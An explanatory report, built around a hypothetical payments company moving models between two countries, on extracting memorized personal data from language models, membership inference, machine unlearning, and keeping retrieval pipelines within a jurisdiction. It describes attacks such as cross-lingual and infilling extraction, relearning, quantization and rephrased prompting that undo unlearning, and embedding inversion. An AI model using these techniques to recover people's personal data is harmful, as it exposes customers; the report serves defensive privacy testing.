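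A model can reveal in one language what it memorized in another. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web pages containing email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles. They translated the text before each item into French, Italian, Spanish and German, then asked models to continue it. A search for 600 of the translations found no copies online, so the models had probably not been trained on the translated text.

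| Item | Model | Recovered with the English text | Recovered with the best translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handles | Llama 3.2 3B | 548 | 501 (Italian) |
| Email addresses | Qwen2.5 7B | 328 | 227 (Spanish) |
| Phone numbers | Llama 3.2 3B | 388 | 111 (French or Spanish) |
| Phone numbers | GPT-J 6B, trained mainly on English | 495 | 21 (Spanish) |

The rows show the best cases for each type of item, except the last, which shows how much worse translation worked on an English-centred model. Some of the handles may have been guessable, since a handle often resembles a name elsewhere on the page. Phone numbers are harder to guess, and fewer survived translation.

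Exact wording mattered more than language. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the English text without translating it, the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses. Paraphrasing it in another language reduced this to about a tenth. The payments company should therefore test with the original wording of Country A's records, because a team in Country B that wrote its own questions would probably find much less. Blocking prompts in Country A's language would not be a reliable defence.

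### Recognising a record the attacker already has

An attacker learns less from membership inference than from extraction, because the attacker must already have the record. A match might reveal only that someone is a customer if a payments company trained the model, but it could reveal a diagnosis if an addiction clinic did. Membership inference is also a sensitive test for traces of training data that never appear in the model's output.

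Many studies of the technique on large language models were flawed because they took the training examples from before a certain date and the non-training examples from after it. An attack could then succeed by using differences in topic or style. For some of these datasets, classifiers with no access to the model did better than the published attacks.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad et al., 2026) avoided this problem by rerunning part of a real model's training. Ai2 has published OLMo 2 1B's training data and its exact order. The researchers made 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one from each pair, and inserted it into the last 50 billion tokens of training. Ai2's original model, trained on the same data without the insertions, served as a nearly perfect comparison.

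In a test on 4,832 pairs of new documents, with one document from each pair inserted only once, training left a clear trace on average. The inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's in 85 per cent of pairs. But this rarely identified a particular document. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, comparing the two models caught 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents, and a better statistic caught 8.8 per cent. Attacks that used only the finished model did little better than guessing, with the best scoring 0.566 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

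No outsider would have such a perfect comparison model. A model from another Ai2 run, trained on the same data in a different order, worked almost as well, but an attacker would need the payments company's data to make a similar model, and the company wouldn't publish it. The attacker might have only the public base model that the company started from. In the OLMo experiment, using the published model from just before the final stage as the comparison gave a score of 0.603.

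Payment records may be easier to recognise than these averages suggest. When Banaei and colleagues used the near-perfect comparison and set a separate cutoff for each type of document, they detected 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. They conclude that the attack works better on short, formulaic documents, and payment records are both short and formulaic. Detection also rose with repetition, from 6 per cent of papers after one copy to 41 per cent after four and 79 per cent after eight, though the figures for four and eight copies each come from only about 100 pairs.

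A flagged document may be a false alarm. A test might catch 3.8 per cent of the documents that were in the training data and wrongly flag 1 per cent of those that were not. If only 0.2 per cent of the documents tested were in the training data, more than 99 per cent of the test's flags are wrong. If half of them were, 79 per cent of the flags are correct. The test is therefore not much use to an attacker who doesn't already have a good idea of who is likely to be a customer.

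Groups of records are much easier to detect than individual ones. With the near-perfect comparison, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, compared with 87 pairs for the earlier published model. Someone in Country B could therefore learn that Country A's records went into the model without being able to tell which customers they belonged to. Such a result may or may not count as legal proof.

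Even that result depends on having unseen documents of the same type. The model had become better at predicting scientific papers in general, so papers that Banaei and colleagues had deliberately left out of training also became more probable, by 0.042 per token on a logarithmic scale. Training on a particular paper added only another 0.023. If the payments company compared its shared model with one trained only on Country B's records, the shared model would probably assign a higher probability to nearly every record from Country A, including those of people who opened accounts after training.

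About 89 per cent of the average effect survived the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The company should test the version it plans to export, but it shouldn't expect ordinary fine-tuning to remove the traces.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the company prompts the model with 10,000 randomly chosen records from Country A and recovers none. If the share of recoverable records were q, the chance of finding none would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when q is about 0.0003. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its procedure would recover at most about 0.03 per cent of the records, or about 300 out of 1,000,000.

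This company doesn't need to sample its records. It has all of them and the model's weights, so it can calculate the probability of every continuation directly, without generating text thousands of times. If it tests all 1,000,000 records and finds nothing, the result has no sampling error, but it applies only to the prompts and scoring method used. Cooper and colleagues stress that failing to beat the cutoff is not evidence that the model didn't memorize a record.

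Research on diffusion language models shows how much the test procedure can matter. Most language models write from left to right, but diffusion models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Luo and colleagues gave both kinds of model the beginnings of passages and found that diffusion models leaked substantially less personal data. A company that read only this result might choose a diffusion model to reduce leaks.

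Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, used a test better suited to how diffusion language models work. They fine-tuned two of these models on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, then gave them the emails with only the personal details blanked out. This recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as large a share of the details as prompting with the beginning alone. One model, LLaDA-8B, filled in 40.5 per cent of the email addresses. An ordinary model of similar size recovered 35.9 per cent from the beginning of the text, but outperformed LLaDA when the attack also used the text after the gap.

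An attacker could plausibly have such redacted text. Courts and regulators publish documents with names removed, and the payments company might give Country B's analysts masked copies of Country A's records. The masked records and the model could each look harmless alone, but an analyst with both might be able to recover the masked details. The company's tests should therefore include everything that recipients of the model are likely to have.

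When a test finds no restricted data, a useful report would give the exact model version, the number of records tested and how they were chosen, the prompts, the number of attempts and the controls. It would also include a check that the test can detect memorized records. The company could add some invented customers to the training data, repeat a few of them many times, and confirm that the test finds those few. If the test misses even the heavily repeated ones, its failure to find real customers is very weak evidence that the model doesn't reveal them.

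### Letting a model leave a protected environment

Health researchers already face a version of the payments company's decision. In Britain they often analyse patient records inside trusted research environments, secure computer systems that they can log in to but can't copy data from. Staff check every result before it leaves. They can check a table, for instance, by looking for groups so small that someone could recognise a patient, but they can't check a model's weights this way.

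GRAIMATTER, a British research project, published recommendations in 2022 for releasing trained models from these environments. It advised researchers to plan for the release before they start training and to simulate attacks on the model while it is still inside. If the risk is too high, the environment can keep the model and let outsiders send it queries. For the payments company, that would mean keeping the weights in Country A and answering Country B's requests from there. This would avoid exporting the weights, though any answer containing a record could still be an export.

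SACRO-ML, a software package from the same line of work, automates some of these checks. It runs membership inference attacks and tries to infer missing details about people in the training data. It also examines the model's structure, including whether the model has too many parameters for the amount of training data. That check is easier to apply to a small statistical model than to a language model. Even the small adapter described earlier has 16.8 million parameters and would train on only 1,000,000 records from Country A, so it would look risky whether or not it had memorized anyone's data.

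Passing such tests doesn't settle whether the researchers were allowed to use the data. The Foresight model predicts patients' future health from their medical histories. Its developers trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, inside NHS England's secure environment. In June 2025 NHS England paused the project after doctors' organisations objected to the use of family doctors' records that the health service had collected for COVID-19 research. Their objection was about permission and consultation, so passing every extraction test would not have answered it. The objection resembles an origin test, even though the records had stayed inside the secure environment.

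The EU's health data regulation will legally require a release decision for many projects. Its main rules on research and other secondary uses apply from March 2029. Researchers will work in secure environments and may download only non-personal data, after the responsible authority has reviewed it. The regulation allows training algorithms on health data, but permission to train a model in the environment does not include permission to remove its weights. If the weights still contain personal data, the researchers would have to leave the model in the environment.

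## Removing restricted data from a trained model

Suppose the payments company has trained its shared model on all 5,000,000 records, and its tests show that the model reveals some of Country A's customers. Deleting those customers' rows from the database wouldn't change the trained model, so the company considers machine unlearning. Researchers use "forget set" for the data whose influence they want to remove and "retain set" for the data the model should keep.

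The most reliable approach is to discard the model and train a new one without the forget set. If the company drops all 1,000,000 of A's records and keeps its batch size of 1,000, retraining takes 4,000 updates instead of 5,000, so removing a fifth of the data takes four-fifths of the original compute. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need less compute, which they judge by how closely the result resembles a retrained model.

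### Exact unlearning

Unlearning is exact if the result is distributed as if the company had retrained without the forget set. In symbols, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), F) ∈ S] = Pr[Train(D ∖ F) ∈ S]

where D is all the training data, F is the forget set and D ∖ F is what remains. The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random. Two runs on the same records in a different order produce different weights, so nobody can confirm exact unlearning by comparing two files. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, add that giving the same answers to a fixed list of prompts isn't enough either. The guarantee has to come from the procedure.

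The best-known procedure is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, designed to avoid full retraining:

1. The company divides its records into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models never exchange weights or gradients.
3. Within a shard, it adds the records in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
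4. To answer a question, it runs all the models and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote.
5. To delete a record, it goes back to the copy saved before that record's slice and retrains that one model from there.

With 20 equal shards, each model learns from 250,000 records. Deleting one record means retraining one model, and slicing saves up to a third of that work on average.

The savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. If the company mixed its records at random and then received 50 deletion requests at once, the chance that a given shard held none of the affected records would be (19/20)⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. The company would have to retrain about 92 per cent of the shards, on about 4.6 million records. Withdrawing all of Country A's records would affect all 20 shards, since each would contain about 50,000 of them.

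If the company had sorted its records by country, A's would fill 4 shards and B's would fill the other 16. It could then delete A's 4 models and keep using the other 16 without retraining. The removal would be exact because none of those 16 models was trained on A's records.

Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company whose customers in three countries request deletion at different rates. They grouped records into shards by how likely the owner was to ask for deletion. This reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy was 94.4 per cent, versus 95.7 per cent for randomly mixed shards.

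Sharding also reduces accuracy because each model trains on less data. With 20 shards, the loss was under 2 percentage points on simple tasks such as reading house numbers. On ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 categories, the loss was about 19 points in top-five accuracy, the share of photos for which the right category was among the model's top five guesses. Starting each shard's model from one trained on public data greatly reduced the loss. On a smaller photo collection with 10 shards, this kept the loss in top-five accuracy below 1 point.

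SISA is rarely used for large language models. According to the review *SoK* (2026), using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but leaves more models to train and maintain. A chatbot with 20 shards would also have to run 20 models for every token it wrote. Adapters reduce the computation required, but *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes that exact unlearning systems require changes to the original training process, so they can't remove data from a shared model that the company has already trained in the ordinary way.

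An ordinary mixture-of-experts model doesn't allow the clean removal that FlexOlmo does. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found that in the DeepSeek and Qwen model families, data from the forget set activates many experts, so deleting one expert would leave much of the data's influence in the model.

### Replaying the training run

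A company can also get an exact result with a single model if it prepares in advance. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) built software that logs which records went into each batch, along with the random seeds and learning rate. To delete records, the software returns to a checkpoint from before training used any of them. It then repeats the rest of the run, leaving those records' places in the batches empty.

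He deleted a random 5 per cent of the training examples in this way from a version of Pythia with 2,775,208,960 weights. Every weight matched the result of a separate run without those examples. This is a narrower kind of exactness than the one defined above, because it reproduces one particular run. It also requires the same software and hardware.

Replay saves little computation when the deleted records are scattered through training. If 50 deleted records are spread at random over the payments company's 5,000 updates, the first one appears about 2 per cent of the way through on average, so the company has to repeat the remaining 98 per cent. If the company removes all of Country A's records, the first batch almost certainly contains some of them, so it has to repeat the whole run.

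### Certified removal

Certified removal relaxes the exact definition by requiring only that the updated model be hard to tell apart from one retrained without the withdrawn data. The usual standard limits the difference between the two models using the ε and δ of differential privacy. Unlike differentially private training, certified removal lets the model learn freely from a record until someone withdraws it.

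An early method estimates, in a single calculation, how the weights would differ if the company had retrained without the record. The estimate is slightly wrong, so the method adds random noise to hide the error. The proof that this works applies to simple models such as linear regression, where the loss has a single lowest point and its curvature shows roughly where that point moves when a record is removed. The proof doesn't cover large neural networks, because their loss has no single lowest point.

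Bourtoule and colleagues explain that the method handled neural networks by training most of the network on public data or with differential privacy. If the payments company did this, the certificate would cover the simple layer on top and would depend on the rest of the network having been trained without Country A's records or with differential privacy. Newer methods extend certificates to neural networks under other assumptions, but none of the unlearning methods in the experiments below comes with a certificate.

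### Approximate methods

Approximate methods start from the trained weights and adjust them, in the hope of ending up close to a retrained model. Most of them minimise a combination of two losses:

λ_F · L_forget + λ_R · L_retain

L_retain is usually the ordinary training loss on data the model should keep, and the two λs set the balance. The methods differ mainly in L_forget.

Gradient ascent makes the records in the forget set less probable. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write its loss as

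L_GA = E[log π_θ(x)]

where π_θ(x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives record x, and E is the average over the forget set. The loss has no lower limit. Reducing a record's probability from one in a billion to one in a billion billion counts for as much as the first reduction from certainty to one in a billion. The process can therefore keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the record, and damage its general use of language. It also doesn't reverse the original training, because it calculates its gradients at the final weights and not at the weights the record originally changed.

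Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a technique for training models on answers that people like or dislike, and treats the forget set as disliked answers. Its loss can be written as

L_NPO = (2/β) · E[log(1 + (π_θ(x) / π_ref(x))^β)]

where π_ref(x) is the probability the original model gave the record and β controls how quickly the pressure eases. At the start the two probabilities are equal, and the push on each record is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, once a record's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the push is only about 2 per cent as strong. The loss can't fall below zero, so the method is less likely to wreck the model.

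Representation methods change the model's internal calculations instead of its output probabilities. The best-known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), whose loss is

L_RMU = E[Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²]

where h(t) is the list of numbers inside the model at token t, u is a fixed random direction and c sets how far to push. When the model reads text from the forget set, its internal numbers move towards something meaningless. A second term keeps them close to the original values on the retain set.

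Some methods leave the weights unchanged and put special examples or instructions in the prompt. They can change what a hosted assistant says but, like an output filter, they don't protect weights that the company sends abroad.

### How researchers test removal

Most experiments use small, artificial or well-defined forget sets. TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and researchers usually remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. MUSE uses news articles and Harry Potter material, and tests whether a model can still continue the text or answer questions about it. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics such as biological weapons and hacking. For TOFU and MUSE, researchers can retrain a model without the forget set and compare it with the unlearned model.

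A score of zero on the forgotten questions is not necessarily ideal, because a model retrained without the data would still guess some answers correctly. Someone could use the difference to work out what the company removed. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison on TOFU in which the GradDiff method suppressed the forgotten answers strongly but scored poorly on privacy, because it had moved too far from the retrained reference model. Leaving privacy out of the overall score put GradDiff ahead of methods that had beaten it when privacy was included.

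The experiments described below mostly use open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, so their results may not carry over exactly to larger models. But they show why an answer that doesn't reveal restricted data in response to an ordinary question is poor evidence that the data has been removed.

### Brief retraining can bring the data back

In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small amount of data and checks whether the model also recovers the rest of the forget set. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tried this on Llama 2 7B with the MUSE news articles, fine-tuning for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP's hacking questions. They fine-tuned the model on 80 per cent of the forget set and tested it on the other 20 per cent, selected so that the two parts had as little information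 in common as possible.

| Test | Method | Original model | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing news text (score out of 100) | NPO | 56.3 | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| Reproducing news text (score out of 100) | PARS, a defence | 56.3 | 0.9 | 26.8 |
| Hacking questions (% correct) | RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Hacking questions (% correct) | MCU with two other techniques, a defence | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

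The news result partly reflects new learning, since the attackers supplied some of the articles. With two weaker methods, the model ended up scoring higher than the original. The hacking result is better evidence that the knowledge was still there, because the attackers didn't train on the questions they tested. Before the fine-tuning, RMU looked almost perfect because the model's score on those questions was close to the 25 per cent or so expected from random guessing.

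Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the directions in which a model's internal numbers vary. A few directions account for most of the variation, and ordinary unlearning mainly changes those. Fine-tuning easily reverses these changes, often by more than 90 per cent. Their defence, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the main directions from the calculation so that unlearning has to work through those that account for less variation. In the combination shown in the table, MCU also barely affected general knowledge. The model scored 64.7 on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with 65.1 for the original and 52.8 after RMU.

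Fine-tuning on harmless data can also restore forgotten facts, so the payments company's model might reveal A's records even if nobody in Country B has them to fine-tune on. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, had Llama 2 7B unlearn ten TOFU authors and then tested whether it would give their full names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on similarly worded questions about *different* authors' names brought the forgotten names back within a few updates, while fine-tuning on other facts about the same authors did not.

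This is a serious problem for payment data, because Country B's records have the same layout as Country A's, which makes their text very similar. A team in B could accidentally restore some of A's data by fine-tuning the exported model on its own new records.

Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the forget set in varied sentence structures before unlearning. The model then forgot faster, kept more of its other abilities and was harder to restore. The payments company could try this by writing each of A's records in several layouts.

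### Compressing the model can undo the removal

Companies often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer digits, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5, so quantization erases the change.

*QUAIL* (2026) found that with 4-bit quantization, which allows only 16 values, more than 99.9 per cent of weights typically rounded to the same value before and after standard unlearning. In some settings, quantization restored over 80 per cent of the forgotten knowledge without any attack on the model. The payments company could test the full-size model, find nothing and then ship a compressed version that reveals customers' data.

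Recovery through quantization is probably the easiest of these failures to fix. *QUAIL* makes unlearning's changes to the weights large enough to survive rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a large improvement on Llama 2 7B from perturbing only about 0.1 per cent of the weights. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit compression made the model somewhat less useful.

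Even a method that holds up well can leave some leakage. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised the score for reproducing MUSE news text from 1.1 to 5.8, and the score for answering questions about it from 19.4 to 28.8. The company should test every compressed version it plans to use, as well as versions that a recipient could easily make.

### Asking differently, or asking again

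Rephrasing a question can recover answers that a model was meant to have unlearned, without any change to its weights. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write and refine prompts for another that had unlearned 10 per cent of the TOFU dataset. Across the seven unlearning methods tested, the original questions recovered at most 4.75 per cent of the answers, while the refined prompts recovered between 8 and 60 per cent. The model writing the prompts could see the correct answers, so a real attacker might recover fewer.

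Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, found much higher leak rates with a similar approach on Llama 3.2 3B. Across four unlearning methods, between 72.8 and 84.3 per cent of responses leaked, compared with 87.5 per cent before unlearning. These figures come from only 40 questions and include fairly slight leaks. The researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Simply translating the questions into other languages produced leaks only 2.95 per cent of the time.

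Asking the same question repeatedly can also recover data that unlearning was meant to remove. Standard tests often use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token, while deployed assistants usually pick among several likely ones. If unlearning has made only the first token of a secret unlikely, that token may be missing from most answers, but once the model picks it, the rest of the secret can follow with high probability.

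Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how often at least one of several answers revealed a forgotten TOFU fact, using Llama 3.2 1B:

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE, a defence | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

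The retrained model never saw the facts, so its 62.2 per cent comes from guessing. NPO scores 74.5 per cent, and only the difference of about 12 percentage points is leakage. A ten-digit account number is far harder to guess than an invented author's profession, so a retrained payments model would score close to zero on account numbers, and even a few correct answers from an unlearned model would be suspicious.

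RULE repeatedly samples answers during unlearning, adds the leaking ones to the forget set and trains against them too. It worked very well here, but the gap between 4.1 and 62.2 per cent also shows that the resulting model doesn't behave like a retrained one. RULE suppresses correct guesses along with remembered facts. This isn't exact unlearning, but it might be acceptable for a company trying to stop leaks.

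Leakage also depended on the sampling settings, rising much less when the model could choose only among the few most probable tokens. A company that hosts the model can enforce this setting, but anyone with the weights can change it.

### Information left inside the model

A model can also stop giving an answer while its internal calculations still contain it. To check for this, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained small decoders to turn the internal numbers at each layer into text. On a MUSE question about the year a television presenter had hosted a stag party, the model answered 2004 after NPO, but a decoder four layers from the end gave the correct year, 2005. They found similar leaks across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

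They also proved that this can happen in principle. The last step of a language model converts internal numbers into token probabilities, and it can ignore some directions in those numbers. Information stored in such a direction would not affect the output, but anyone who read the internal numbers could still recover it. Their defence, PARS, trains the model to defeat the decoders. It improved resistance to relearning, as the table above shows, but the model trained with it still leaked 73.7 per cent of the TOFU answers within 64 attempts, only slightly less than the 75.9 per cent leaked with NPO.

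Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tried to measure how much remains. They used simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal numbers whether a text belonged to the forget set. They then divided the information in the original model into two parts:

information in the original = information removed + residual knowledge

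Residual knowledge is the information about the forget set that the original and unlearned models share. If the original model held 0.8 bits of information about whether a text was in the forget set, and the two models shared 0.6, unlearning would have removed only 0.2. In experiments on TOFU and MUSE, classifiers could still identify the forget set after every major unlearning method tested, and models with more residual knowledge tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the data.

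To interpret such a score, the payments company would need to compare it with the score from a retrained model, because only the excess is evidence of incomplete removal. A classifier could tell A's records from B's by their phone prefixes or currency, even inside a model that had never trained on either. Similarly, a decoder trained on the forgotten records may learn from them to guess common answers.

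### Removing a whole country

Country A's records are very different from the forget sets in these benchmarks. The largest common TOFU test removes 400 questions about 20 invented people who appear nowhere else. The payments company would have to remove the records of 1,000,000 real customers, which make up a fifth of its training data, and those customers' details may also appear in records it wants to keep.

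Payments between the two countries are a particular problem because A's copy of the record is in the forget set and B's copy is in the retain set. If a customer in A pays a landlord in B every month, the forgetting loss makes her account number less probable while the retaining loss makes it more probable. Even perfect retraining on B's records would still teach the model her number. Before unlearning, the company therefore has to find any matching records in B's data that the law also restricts. Indirect references, such as a support email that mentions the payment, are harder to find than exact copies.

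Removing one customer can also damage what the model knows about others. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that models often store unrelated people, brands or concepts in overlapping ways, so unlearning one can degrade the model's knowledge of another. Someone could exploit this by requesting the deletion of one subject to damage what the model knows about a different one. The paper's defence looks for such overlaps before unlearning and then repairs the affected knowledge, but removing a million customers would mean checking far more overlaps.

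Unlearning also saves less computation when the forget set is this large. One pass through A's records takes 1,000 batches. If the company pairs each with a batch from B to preserve the model's abilities, the total is 2,000 batches, half as many as retraining on B's 4,000,000 records. Two passes would take about as much computation as retraining, without the guarantee that retraining provides. If the company started from a base model trained only on public text, it would probably do better to return to that model and fine-tune it on B's records alone.

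Approximate unlearning makes more sense for a small group, such as 300 customers whose details turned up in an extraction test. The company still has to deal with earlier copies of the model. Li and colleagues cite attacks that recover deleted data by comparing the model before and after unlearning. If a team in Country B already has the old weights, sending it the new ones could reveal the customers the company tried to remove. Checkpoints, compressed copies and smaller models trained on the old model's answers may still contain the customers' data.

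### Which legal tests removal could satisfy

Exact unlearning could satisfy a content test for Country A's records, as long as the same restricted data doesn't remain in Country B's records. Approximate unlearning probably couldn't satisfy it if the company exports the weights, because the recipient could fine-tune the model, compress it, query it without limit and read its internal values. The EDPB's standard requires an insignificant likelihood of extraction for every customer, and no method tested here resisted all of these attacks.

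Approximate unlearning is more likely to pass an access test if the company keeps the weights in Country A and people in Country B can only send questions. They then can't fine-tune or compress the model, and the company can limit how many answers they get and how varied those answers are. The company would still have to test the model with rephrased and repeated questions, preferably comparing its answers with those of a retrained model. Under a rule with a threshold of 10,000 customers, reducing the number of exposed customers could be enough even if a few remained exposed.

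Any model derived from the old weights fails an origin test because it is still built from the unlawfully moved records. A regulator like South Korea's could order the company to destroy the model even if every attack on it failed. To pass, the company could train a replacement from a clean base on B's records alone or, in a sorted SISA system, keep the 16 models that never used A's data. It would still have to answer for the original export.

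## Keeping retrieval stores and model calls inside a jurisdiction

The payments company can keep many of Country A's facts out of the model's weights by putting them in the retrieval store that its support assistant searches. The company splits each document into passages and stores each passage with its embedding and labels such as customer number, country and date. The labels let the company find everything about one customer, choose which servers hold it, and delete it without retraining a model.

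Answering questions is harder to control because each question passes through several services, often run by different companies, and most of these services receive some of the customer's data.

### One question, six services

Suppose a customer in Country A asks, "Why hasn't the clinic's refund reached my account?" The company runs the assistant's front end in A but has left everything else on its existing servers in Country B. The question then takes this route:

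1. An embedding service turns the question into a list of numbers.
2. The index compares that list with the stored embeddings and returns the 50 closest passages.
3. A reranker, a slower model that reads the question alongside each passage, picks the best five.
4. The language model reads the question and those five passages and writes an answer.
5. A cache keeps the answer, or part of the model's calculation, to speed up later requests.
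6. A log records the exchange so that engineers can investigate faults.

| Service in Country B | What leaves Country A | How to keep it in A |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding service | The full question | Run an embedding model in A |
| Index | Every restricted passage and its embedding | Build a separate index in A |
| Reranker | The question and 50 passages, 45 of which the answer never uses | Run the reranker in A |
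| Language model | The question and five passages | Use a model hosted in A, or redact the text first |
| Cache | The answer or partial calculations | Keep the cache in A |
| Log | Potentially all the text above | Keep the log in A and send B only error counts |

The largest export happens when the company loads A's documents into the index in B, before anyone asks a question. But if the company moved only the index to A, it would still send 50 passages to the reranker in B for every question. The question is restricted data too, since it links a customer to a clinic. Embedding it in A and sending only the embedding abroad wouldn't solve this. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that someone who intercepts a query's embedding may be able to turn it back into text.

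### Regional indexes and permission filters

The simplest arrangement is one index per country. Country A's index can hold every document because Country B doesn't restrict exports. B's index holds everything except A's restricted documents.

The company could instead keep one combined index in A and let staff in B search the unrestricted part. The timing of the permission check would then matter. Suppose an employee in B searches for refunds that clinics refused, and 47 of the 50 closest passages are restricted. If the software filters after the search, the employee gets three results, even if B has dozens of relevant passages ranked lower. The software will also have loaded the 47 restricted passages, which could end up in a reranker or an error log in B. Filtering before the search avoids both problems, because the index compares the question only with passages the employee may see.

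Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, filters first when it searches its regulatory filings. De Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*, give the score of a passage d for a question q as

S(d | q) = α · S_semantic(d, q) + (1 − α) · S_keyword(d, q)

where S_semantic measures similarity of meaning, S_keyword measures shared words, and α sets the balance. Only passages that pass a scope check, such as coming from the right year's filing, can become candidates. The company's concern was that mixing evidence from different cases could produce legally incoherent answers, but the same check could use a country label.

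As with adapters, controlling who gets answers doesn't help if the restricted data is already on a server in B.

Filters also need up-to-date labels. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes an automated system that checks the identities of consumer credit applicants. The lender's compliance team dropped an extra check for some applicants, but the new policy document had to be approved before it could enter the retrieval store. The system kept applying the old policy until internal audit noticed. A change in A's law could leave the payments company's labels out of date in the same way.

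### Redacting what a third-party model receives

If the company wants to use a language model hosted abroad, it can run the other services in A and remove restricted data from what it sends to the model. Guda and colleagues' system protects the call to a third-party model as follows:

1. Software extracts only the fields that the identity check needs from an applicant's documents.
2. A redaction proxy, a program between the company's systems and the model, removes personal identifiers or replaces them with placeholders.
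3. The software strips out any remaining free text.
4. A final check decides whether the result may leave the controlled environment. If not, a person handles the case.

The table linking placeholders to real people never leaves that environment. The system resolved about four in five cases the same day, whereas the earlier process typically took two to three days. The other fifth went to human reviewers, who finished within a week. Some of these cases needed information that the software hadn't extracted, so redaction created extra work for staff.

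Guda and colleagues don't report how often the proxy missed an identifier. They acknowledge that their compliance checks can pass even when the proxy misses one, when a program calls the model directly, or when the proxy itself is outside the required jurisdiction.

They also argue that what reaches the model is no longer personal data. That is doubtful under the EDPB's draft guidelines if the provider works on the lender's behalf, because the lender holds the table that identifies everyone. The US rule on bulk data applies even to de-identified records.

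For the payments company, this method would suit a refund decision based on an amount, a date and an error code. It would suit the support assistant less well, because a customer's complaint is mostly free text.

### Using a weaker model at home

Ontario Power Generation can't send sensitive regulatory data to cloud services outside Canada. When the company built its pipeline, its main AI provider's image-reading service didn't meet that requirement. The regulatory filings contain many charts and figures, so the pipeline sends these to a less capable model hosted in Canada, which extracts the information and returns it to the main model as text.

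De Costa and colleagues consider the Canadian model a weaker general reasoner but good enough for this job, though they don't compare the two models' accuracy. The company logged 67 passage searches and seven full-document readings, so the weaker model affects at most a small share of the retrieval work.

This works only if the main model is also allowed to receive the extracted text. If the payments company had a local model describe a scanned bank statement and then sent the description to a model in B, the company would still be exporting the customer's data.

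### Recovering text from embeddings

A company that keeps its documents in A but exports their embeddings, which are lists of numbers, still risks exposing the text. An attacker may be able to reconstruct it through embedding inversion. The attacker trains one model to predict a text from its embedding, then computes the predicted text's embedding and compares the two embeddings. A second model uses the difference to correct the prediction, and the attacker repeats the process.

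Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested this on 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long, with up to five rounds of correction. The table shows the percentage of texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base, an older open model |
|---|---|---|---|
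| Health-related prompts | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General prompts | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Computer code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five GPUs, which a determined attacker could manage. The health prompts were not patient records, and many may have been easy to guess because they used stock phrases. Payment records are also repetitive, but passages in a retrieval store are usually much longer than 80 characters, so exact recovery should be rarer.

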